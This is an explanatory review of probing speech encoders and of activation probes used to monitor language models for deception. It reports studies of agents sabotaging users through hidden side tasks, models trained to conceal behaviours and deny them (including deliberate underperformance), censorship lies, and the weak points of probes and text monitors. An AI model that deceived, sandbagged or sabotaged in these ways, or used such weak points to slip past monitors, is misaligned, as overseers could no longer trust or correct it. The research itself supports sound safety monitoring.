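# Layer-by-layer studies of speech encoders and the use of activation probes to monitor language models

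## Speech encoders, language models and probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal state of a neural network. The network processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers, called activations, that anyone running the network can read. Researchers first built probes to study what networks encode, such as parts of speech in a text model, or speech sounds and speaker identity in an audio model. More recently, some have proposed using probes to monitor language models. The probe runs alongside the model and sends an alert when the model's activations resemble those from the probe's training examples of deception or misuse (a user's attempt to get harmful help).

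It is hard to tell from language models alone whether such an alarm can be trusted. A deception probe requires examples in which the model really is deceptive, and outsiders can seldom be sure what a model internally represents as true. Speech deepfake detection is a similar technical problem with more reliable labels, since whoever synthesises a recording knows that it is fake. It also has many public test sets. For example, El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained classifiers on six speech encoders and reported results for ten pairings of training and test data, which covered English, Chinese and Spanish speech, partly faked recordings, songs and altered background sound. Such results are relevant to language-model alarms to the extent that the networks and labels in the two fields are alike.

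### How speech encoders work

A speech encoder is a network pretrained on large amounts of audio that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern that most later encoders follow. The input is the raw waveform, 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolutional blocks slide small filters along the signal and shorten it, the first by a factor of five and the other six by a factor of two each. This produces one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or every 20 milliseconds, and each vector summarises 25 milliseconds of sound. The vectors then pass through 12 or 24 transformer layers. Each layer recomputes every vector using information from all the others, so each vector comes to depend on the whole recording. A four-second clip yields about 200 vectors at each layer, each with 768 or 1,024 entries.

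Pretraining needs no transcripts. It hides part of the audio and makes the network work out what is missing. In wav2vec 2.0 the masking covers about half of all time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each hidden step the network must pick the true content out of 101 candidates: the right one and 100 distractors from other hidden steps of the same recording. With *c* for the network's output at that step, *q* for the true candidate and κ for a constant, the loss is

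−log [ exp(sim(*c*, *q*)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(*c*, *q̃*)/κ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all 101 candidates *q̃*. This is a contrastive objective. Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XLS-R*, kept it and scaled up the data to 128 languages.

*HuBERT* replaces the multiple-choice test with prediction of a category. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted short frames of audio into 100 clusters by simple acoustic features and trained a network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame. They then sorted the frames into 500 clusters using the first network's sixth-layer activations, and trained a second network to predict those. *WavLM* adds denoising. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mixed noise or a second voice into a fifth of the training recordings and trained the network to predict the clusters of the clean speech. Without this extra task, later classifiers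 that used the network's activations to work out who spoke when had an error rate of 6.03%, compared with 4.55% with it.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead trained Whisper to transcribe speech, using people's transcripts from the internet as labels. Its encoder takes a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and halves its length to reach the same rate of one vector per 20 milliseconds. A second network, the decoder, turns those vectors into text.

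| Encoder | Input | Transformer layers | Pretraining audio | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Waveform | 12 or 24 | 960 or 53,200 hours, English | Pick the hidden content from 101 candidates |
| XLS-R | Waveform | Up to 48 | 436,000 hours, 128 languages | As wav2vec 2.0 |
| HuBERT | Waveform | 12, 24 or 48 | 960 or 60,000 hours, English | Predict the cluster of hidden frames |
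| WavLM | Waveform | 12 or 24 | 960 or 94,000 hours, English | As HuBERT, with added noise or voices |
| Whisper | Mel spectrogram | 4 to 32 | 680,000 hours with transcripts | Write the transcript |

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its activation at a given token therefore depends only on what stands to the left, while a speech encoder draws on sound from both directions. Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, list further differences: text comes in units from a fixed vocabulary, whereas speech is continuous, far longer as a sequence, and has no obvious boundaries between units. For monitoring, the output matters more. An encoder produces only vectors, so a probe on it classifies the recording. A language model generates text and takes its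 own words back in as input, and the designers of a deception probe want to classify the model's conduct. (Whisper contains both kinds of network, since its decoder is a language model that conditions on audio.)

### Probes and pooling

A linear probe on layer *l* computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *h* is the activation at that layer, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it. Training fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples and leaves the network frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. On the larger wav2vec 2.0 model this adds 1,025 trainable numbers to a network of 317 million.

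Some researchers use larger classifiers, such as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a network with one or more hidden layers. El Kheir and colleagues used two classifiers, one with two hidden layers of 128 units and the other a much more complex design called AASIST, which connects time and frequency features in a graph. Success with a larger classifier is weaker evidence that the encoder represents the label in a simple form.

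The formula takes one vector, but a recording produces hundreds, so pooling combines them into one. Mean pooling averages them. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, averaged over all the frames of a word, but only over the middle third of a phone (a single speech sound), because neighbouring sounds blur its edges. El Kheir and colleagues used attentive pooling, which takes a mean and standard deviation over time with weights learned in training. A probe on a language model can likewise average over all tokens, read only the last one, or score each token and keep the highest score. A poor choice can hide a signal that the layer contains. For example, if half a second of a ten-second recording is fake, that half-second supplies 25 of the 500 vectors, and averaging dilutes its signal twentyfold.

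### Four ways to ask what a layer holds

The most direct method is to train a separate probe on every layer and compare the scores. The scores measure how easily a shallow classifier can extract a given kind of information, which *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) calls *accessibility*. A good score shows that the label can be extracted with that probe and on that data, but a bad score is less conclusive because the training may have gone wrong. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) found that speech recognisers built on layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model failed to converge, although another measure found a fair amount of phonetic content in those layers. Training a probe on every layer also takes a lot of compute, and both studies skipped every other layer of the large encoders.

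An approach that needs less computation trains one classifier on a weighted sum of all the layers, Σ *a_l* *h_l*. The classifier learns a score *s_l* for each layer, and the softmax *a_l* = exp(*s_l*) / Σ exp(*s_k*) makes the weights positive and sums them to one. This works well for building a good classifier. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, switching from the last layer of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model to a weighted sum cut the phone error rate from 28.37% to 5.74%. There is only poor evidence that the weights also show which layers hold the information, though many researchers read them that way. The same study compared the weights with the scores of single layers, after putting all layers on a common numerical scale. The rank correlation was 0.39 for phone recognition, 0.49 for speaker identification, 0.37 for emotion recognition and 0.71 for speech enhancement.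 For voice conversion it was −0.69, so the layers with larger weights tended to do worse. Without the common scale, the weights can mislead badly. The last layer of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model, whose activations are tiny, received an extremely large weight even though it held little useful information. El Kheir and colleagues rely partly on such weights for their account of deepfake detection, so the account depends more on their further test, in which they cut off the upper layers and measured the error again.

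Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the activations *X* with a reference *Y*, such as spectrogram features or phone labels, without training a task classifier. It finds the weighted sums *v*·*X* and *w*·*Y* that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations into a score of at most 1. Pasad and her co-authors chose it in 2021 because the results of trained classifiers depend on design decisions in ways that are hard to trace. In their 2022 comparison, the CCA score for word content had a mean rank correlation of 0.90 with the performance of single layers over ten combinations of task and encoder, against 0.66 for learned weights. The tasks were speech recognition and language understanding, where word content helps, so the figure does not apply to detecting the traces of a speech synthesiser. CCA is still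 used on newer designs, and *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) applies it to phones, speakers and emotion. Its main limit is that it finds only linear relationships, as *A Quantitative Approach to Understand Self-Supervised Models as Cross-lingual Feature Extractors* (2023) points out. With a yes-or-no label such as real or fake, CCA also reduces to the correlation achieved by the best linear predictor, so it is no longer independent of probes.

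Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it captures nonlinear relationships too. For vectors with hundreds of entries it is hard to compute directly. Pasad and her co-authors therefore sorted the activations into 500 clusters for phones, or 5,000 for words, and computed

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *y*) log [ *p*(*c*, *y*) / (*p*(*c*) *p*(*y*)) ]

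between cluster *c* and label *y*. Clustering can only discard information. A high value is thus good evidence that the layer separates the labels in a broad way, while a low value may mean that the difference was too faint to shape the clusters. That is a real concern for deepfakes, in which the artifacts (the traces left by synthesis or processing) may be slight compared with the differences between words and voices. Both CCA and mutual information, as Pasad and her co-authors applied them, looked only at short segments. Transformer layers can spread information about a sound across the rest of the recording, so a falling curve may show that it has moved elsewhere and not that it is gone.

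### Measures of error

A detector gives each item a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which items are flagged. A higher threshold flags fewer real items but misses more fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real items flagged. With 1,000 real and 1,000 fake clips, an EER of 5% means that the detector misses 50 fakes and flags 50 real clips at that threshold. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

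AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random fake clip scores higher than a random real one. In the example, that is the share of the million possible pairs that the detector ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The EER fixes only one point on the curve, so an EER of 5% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.9025 to 0.9975.

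Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures how well a detector works under a strict limit on false alarms, which neither figure does. The operator sets the share of harmless items that the detector may flag, then measures the share of bad items it catches. If the limit in the example is 1%, the detector may flag 10 of the 1,000 real clips. Depending on how the scores are spread, a detector with an EER of 5% might then catch anywhere from none of the fakes to 950 of them.

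EER and AUROC also don't measure how well a threshold set in advance will work. Evaluators use the test set's labels to find the EER threshold. If every score drops by the same amount on recordings from a new source, the EER and AUROC don't change, but an alarm that uses the old threshold may stop going off.

### Recoverable and used information

High accuracy shows that a probe can recover a label from the activations. It doesn't show how much of that accuracy is due to what the probe learned in training, or whether the network uses the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first question in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They observed that if a layer preserves everything about its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore created a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags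 at random and trained a probe to predict the tags. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on real parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got much of its score on the real task by memorising words. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but 5.4 points less selective, possibly because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

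Some papers question selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, a measure that also accounts for the probe's complexity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective and contradicted the paper's other evidence. The check is still standard, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same formula and takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property.

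That reading gives a probe too much credit where it could be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose the fake clips in a training set begin with shorter silences. A probe that uses the length of the silence will do well on the true labels and badly on random ones, so it will look highly selective without having learned anything about synthesis. Researchers can design controls for known shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real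 probes at the layers in question beat their controls, by a mean of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best available check for unknown shortcuts is a cross-domain test, which uses data whose sources, recording or prompting conditions, or types of attack differ from those in training.

Control tasks cannot show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. For example, all 101 candidates in the wav2vec 2.0 objective come from the same recording, so knowing who is speaking should do little to tell them apart. Yet a classifier on the frozen activations of the smaller model identified speakers with 75.18% accuracy. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. Intervention can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction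 does not test whether the network needs the information, and a network may well hold the same information along other directions, where a newly trained probe would find it.

A deepfake detector can work without evidence that the encoder uses the artifact it detects, as long as fakes from other sources also contain that artifact. Evidence of use matters more for a deception probe. If the direction the probe reads helps produce the false statement, the signal should appear whenever the model deceives in that way. But if the direction only tracks the topic or wording of the training examples, the model can deceive without any change along it, and the probe will miss the deception.

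## The case for probes as deception monitors

Developers who monitor AI agents mostly use black-box monitors, which read only a model's text or actions and are usually language models themselves. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for using probes in *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. They point out that a strong black-box monitor takes a lot of compute, because a large model has to read everything the agent does. A probe only adds a small calculation to activations that the agent's own model already computes. The best black-box monitors also rely on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which may become less useful for monitoring. Developers have accidentally put training pressure on written reasoning several times, which makes it less reliable, and newer models can do more without writing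 any reasoning.

Some lies also can't be detected from the text alone. If two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal, and only one of them has such a goal, a reader can't tell which is lying. A probe might be able to, if a model's activations differ when it states something it believes to be false.

### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe of this type in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They put each of a set of true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. Since the statement is the same in both, the probe can't use its wording and has to rely on some difference in how the model processes it.

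Two later groups rebuilt the probe but trained it on different tokens. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used every token of the statement except the last five. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Did you lie?*, cut off the last five words and used the five tokens before the cut. The choice of layer also needs care. On the language model Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind would have led von Klinski and colleagues to layer 4 of 80, probably because the two instructions can be told apart even in early layers. They instead followed the original procedure and chose layer 22, which worked best on a separate set of role-played deceptions.

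To use the probe as a monitor, an operator averages its score over the tokens of each reply and sets a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary assistant replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that this caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using single-token scores instead of averages. With the threshold set on averages, the probe caught 73.2%, which is still a good result for a detector that uses so little compute and such simple training data.

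The probe transfers to some other kinds of falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues had Llama answer factual questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters with false beliefs, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says. The probe separated these answers from the model's normal, truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, only the false answers followed a character description, so the description alone was enough to identify them. When they placed the truthful answers after the same description, the AUROC fell to 0.438, which means the probe tended to score true answers as slightly more deceptive than false ones.

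In another of their tests, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The AUROC was 0.170, meaning the true answer got the higher deception score in 83% of pairs. A second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on stories where a character has a reason to lie, did better on both tests (0.819 and 0.393) but was still worse than guessing on the formatting test. True statements that go against an instruction are a known source of false alarms.

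### What counts as a falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome such weaknesses with much more training data and more powerful probes. Because deception usually implies intent, which is hard to establish, they trained the probes to detect a narrower target, knowing falsehoods. A transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before. A true statement, even a misleading one, doesn't count unless the model mistakenly believes it to be false.

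They accept three types of evidence about what a model believes. The transcript may establish the fact, for instance through a tool's output. The model may give a different answer once the researchers remove any pressure or incentive they had added. Or it may have gone through training in which it could not have done well without learning the fact.

A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if the evidence against it is in the transcript, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. All other knowing falsehoods are *introspective*, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal it acquired in training. Researchers can label a contextual falsehood once and use it for any competent model, but they have to establish an introspective one separately for each model. The plan was therefore to train probes on contextual falsehoods, plus some statements that contradict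 well-known facts, and see whether the probes would also detect introspective falsehoods.

The resulting dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, add a follow-up question to conversations from existing datasets. For example, the user might ask "Did you answer accurately?", and whether "Yes" or "No" is true depends on whether the earlier answer was true. In 39,250 of these transcripts, the reply is a stock phrase that occurs under both labels, so a probe has to use the context to classify it correctly. Five families contain lies that models produced themselves, in games such as Werewolf or when instructed or pressured to lie. The other four cover special cases such as very long texts and misreported tool results.

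Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers balanced the two halves for reply length and number of messages to stop probes from using either as a shortcut. When they had the language model Claude Fable 5 recheck a sample, it disagreed with an estimated 0.74% of labels. They acknowledge that only 5.5% of transcripts include written reasoning, that most of the situations are artificial, and that Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47% of the replies. The models they later probed wrote almost none of the replies, so any test on those models' own conduct is a cross-domain test, which makes good results more impressive.

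### Four probe designs

All four probes read the same six layers of a frozen model, spread from 30% to 90% of its depth. In Qwen3.5-397B, which has 60 layers, these are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54. The probes differ in how many tokens they use and how they combine them.

| Probe | Tokens it uses | How it combines the layers | Trainable numbers | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
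| LinearEnsemble | Last one | Averages six linear probes | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Last one | Averages six MLPs with 256 hidden units | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | All of the last question and reply | Joins them at each token | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | All of the last question and reply | Small transformer | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

(The figures are for Qwen3.5-397B. For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the mean over the six single-layer probes.)

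EFC stands for early-fusion covariance. At each token *t* it joins the activations of the six layers into one long vector and compresses that to 64 numbers, *g_t*. Besides the mean of these vectors, it uses their covariance

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ (*g_t* − *ḡ*)(*g_t* − *ḡ*)ᵀ,

where *ḡ* is the mean over the *n* tokens. This matrix records which of the 64 numbers rise and fall together over the course of the text. A linear classifier then takes the averages and 256 features of the covariance as its input. The axial probe makes the fewest assumptions. Each of its four blocks first passes information between tokens and then between layers.

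*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that a single direction at a single layer misses much of the signal. The researchers repeatedly removed the directions they had already found and searched for more. The number of directions that encode deception ranged from 20 in a small Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger ones. Probe accuracy was close to chance in early layers and highest in middle ones.

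### Detecting sabotage by agents

The main test used two collections of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An agent works on an ordinary assignment with access to software tools. In some runs, its instructions also contain a hidden side task that the user didn't ask for. A language-model judge marks the first step where the agent works on the side task. That step and all later ones count as sabotage, while earlier steps and honest runs count as harmless.

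The probes detect false statements, so Hollinsworth and colleagues turned each action into one. After every step they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer for the model, once as "No" and once as "Yes". If *p* is the probability of a falsehood according to the probe, the score of the step is

*p*(transcript with "No") − *p*(transcript with "Yes").

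If the agent has departed from its assignment, "No" is the false answer and the score should be high. Taking the difference between the two scores cancels anything about the conversation that affects both equally.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. These gaps are small, but the probes had a much larger advantage under a strict limit on false alarms. When both detectors could flag 1% of harmless steps in the BashArena runs of Qwen3.5-397B, EFC caught 73% of sabotage steps. The best text monitor with full coverage of the same steps was Qwen3.5-397B itself, which caught 42%. On the runs of the large model Kimi K3, EFC caught 92% and Kimi K3, monitoring its own actions, caught 76%. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the probes take orders of magnitude less compute to run than the text monitors,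 although the agent's model must process an extra question and two answers after every step.

The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The researchers withheld the agents' reasoning from the text monitors to prepare for models whose reasoning is no longer informative. The commercial providers' safety filters also blocked many monitoring requests. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to assess about half of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena. The researchers counted a refusal as the highest level of suspicion, but that also made harmless steps look suspicious. Where refusals were rare, a commercial monitor could match the probes. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of sabotage steps and the best probe caught 64.5%.

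The agent's secret instructions also remain in its context, where they can affect its activations, but the text monitors do not receive them. A probe that only recognised these instructions would not score well, because steps before the side task begins count as harmless. Such steps made up about a third of Qwen3.5-397B's harmless steps on SHADE-Arena. However, an agent that sabotages its user on its own initiative would have no such instructions for a probe to detect.

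It is also unclear which probe an operator should choose. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend EFC or axial. On SHADE-Arena, at the 1% limit, EFC caught 73.0% of sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B and axial caught 50.3%. On another large model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, they caught only 29.1% and 29.9%, and the plain LinearEnsemble did best with 45.6%. The researchers set the thresholds for all these figures on the test data rather than in advance.

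The researchers acknowledge that false positives are also a problem. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because a more general question led to false alarms in long runs. Honest BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B averaged 78 steps. Even at a false-positive rate of 1% per step, more than half of these runs would set off at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step.

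### More data, larger models and few examples

On the three largest agents, increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full 152,980 raised the SHADE-Arena AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and agent. The 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of them. Eleven of the gains were between 0.0005 and 0.026, and the other, for MLPEnsemble on Kimi K3, was 0.175.

The variety of transcripts mattered less than their number. With the number held fixed, adding families produced a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons. This is surprising if, as some critics argue, models represent different types of deception differently.

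Probes also work better on larger models, up to a point. If this trend continues, they will become more useful as models become more dangerous. At the 1% limit on SHADE-Arena, EFC caught 14.0% of sabotage steps by the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, 46.2% at 9 billion, 74.7% at 27 billion and 73.0% at 397 billion. The smallest model is a poor test because it could hardly do the tasks, but other studies also found better detection on larger or more capable models. Boxo and colleagues found chance accuracy on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70–80% on models with more than 7 billion. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and two other detectors on 31 models that they had prompted to lie. The accuracy of all four rose with the model's general capability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

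Large datasets of artificial lies may not resemble the misconduct that matters most, and developers might have only a few real examples of that misconduct. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied how best to use so few examples in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, written for a 2025 workshop. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either equally few negative examples or many. The tasks were to recognise spam (with 1,750 negative examples) and dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B (with 340).

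Using all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Most of this advantage disappeared once there were 50 to 150 positive examples. On spam, doubling the number of positive examples by adding ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, the probes got worse, apparently because they adapted to the language model's style. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

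These results are encouraging for a developer who catches a model misbehaving once or twice and wants to find further cases, but they are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the benefit of extra negative examples did not clearly carry over to new data. When probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, adding the extra examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

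### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues used three tests of introspective falsehoods, which give a black-box monitor little or no evidence to work with. Their baseline was the model's *self-report*. They asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Even a model that always denies lying may give the denial a lower probability when it has lied.

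The first test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers told the model that the answer key gave a different letter, and kept responses that argued for that letter without mentioning the key. They then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in the false answer "Yes". On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report both came close to a perfect AUROC. For this test, the researchers also tried a threshold set in advance to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On all but the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, the axial probe caught 53–97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On those two, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20–97% of honest answers.

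They also tested the probes on political censorship, a more natural kind of lie. They used 90 questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese models often make false claims about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. With the follow-up question, all four FIBS probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models. This is the clearest advantage for probes over asking the model, but the test used only answers that a judge rated extremely deceptive or fully truthful, which left out 81–92% of each model's answers. On older Qwen models, Casademunt and colleagues found that asking the model to classify its own answers worked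 nearly as well as using an uncensored model, and that linear probes did about as well with less computation.

The hidden-goal test most closely matches the worry about scheming models. It used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden behaviour and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers compared a model's false denials of its own behaviour with its honest denials of behaviours it didn't have. They removed the written reasoning before applying the probe.

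| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, axial probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
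| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Does badly at maths in English on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

(The last two columns allow a false-positive rate of up to 2%.)

The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for self-report, and each method did better on four of the eight models. The probe therefore typically had no advantage over the model's own yes-or-no answer, which needs no training data. The probe may still be preferable because developers could more easily train a model, deliberately or not, to give a confident false answer than to hide the belief from its activations. But these models had already been trained to deny their behaviour, and self-report still worked.

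The axial probe improves on earlier ones. It had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, whose own best probe had 0.75, though the two results used different sets of honest answers for comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied it to the puzzle of the two identical denials, using two models that denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully. The probe told the denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which no text monitor could do from the denials alone.

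However, this evidence does not show whether probes can find lies that a model never spells out. To be sure that the denials were lies, the researchers kept only those where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. The probe did not see that reasoning, but a monitor with access to it would have caught the same lies. Lies that the model never spells out are harder to test, because someone first has to establish that they are lies.

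The maths model shows how uncertain such labels are. The probe's AUROC of 0.63 might mean that the probe missed real lies, or that the model didn't connect the question with its own behaviour. To find out, the researchers had the model answer a maths question before they asked about its performance, so that the conversation included an example of it doing poorly. The AUROC rose to 0.93. They conclude that the probe works when the model is aware of its behaviour. This fits the result, but it also means that an auditor would need to know which behaviour to bring up.

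A similar problem arose with the model that promotes a cloud provider, which it does only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. With a free user it behaves like the original model and, if asked, denies having a hidden goal. At the threshold that caught 94% of the lies to business customers, the probe flagged only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no such goal. By their definition the denial would then not be a falsehood, and the probe would be right not to flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would find almost no sign that it steers business customers towards the product.

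## The case against relying on deception probes

Critics doubt that results like these will hold outside the tests that produced them. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and the honest examples usually differ from the dishonest ones in more than honesty. A model may also represent different forms of deception in different ways, in which case a probe trained on some forms would miss the others.

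### Probes that learn something other than truth

The first objection, raised soon after the probes were introduced, is that they can fail on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes also worked on topics they hadn't seen in training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and got similar results. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, but the probes were right only 37–41% of the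 time. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53–60%.

The probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, such as being true and free of negation, true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. All of these give the same labels as truth on the training statements. They are hard to rule out because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to be uncontroversial and well documented.

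Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. A method called contrast-consistent search gives a probe pairs of statements, *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and minimises

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe to assign probabilities to a sentence and its negation, using a loss with two terms. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one towards 0. A probe that tracks truth satisfies both, but so does one that gives every affirmative sentence a 1 and every negated sentence a 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did nearly that at two of the three layers tested, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

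Later researchers put negated statements in their training data, but other shortcuts remained. Von Klinski and colleagues tested three of them on Llama 3.3 70B, using datasets where the suspected cue points to the wrong answer:

- *Likelihood.* Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. The researchers showed the model examples in which wrong answers earned points, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
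- *A character's belief.* The model played someone who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but had no instruction to say so.
- *Compliance.* This is the formatting test described above, where only the wrong answer follows the instructions.

The table gives the AUROC of four linear probes on these tests and on the answers of characters with false beliefs, such as the flat-earther.

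| Training data | Characters, true answers under a neutral prompt | Characters, all answers under the same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
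| Statements plus true answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

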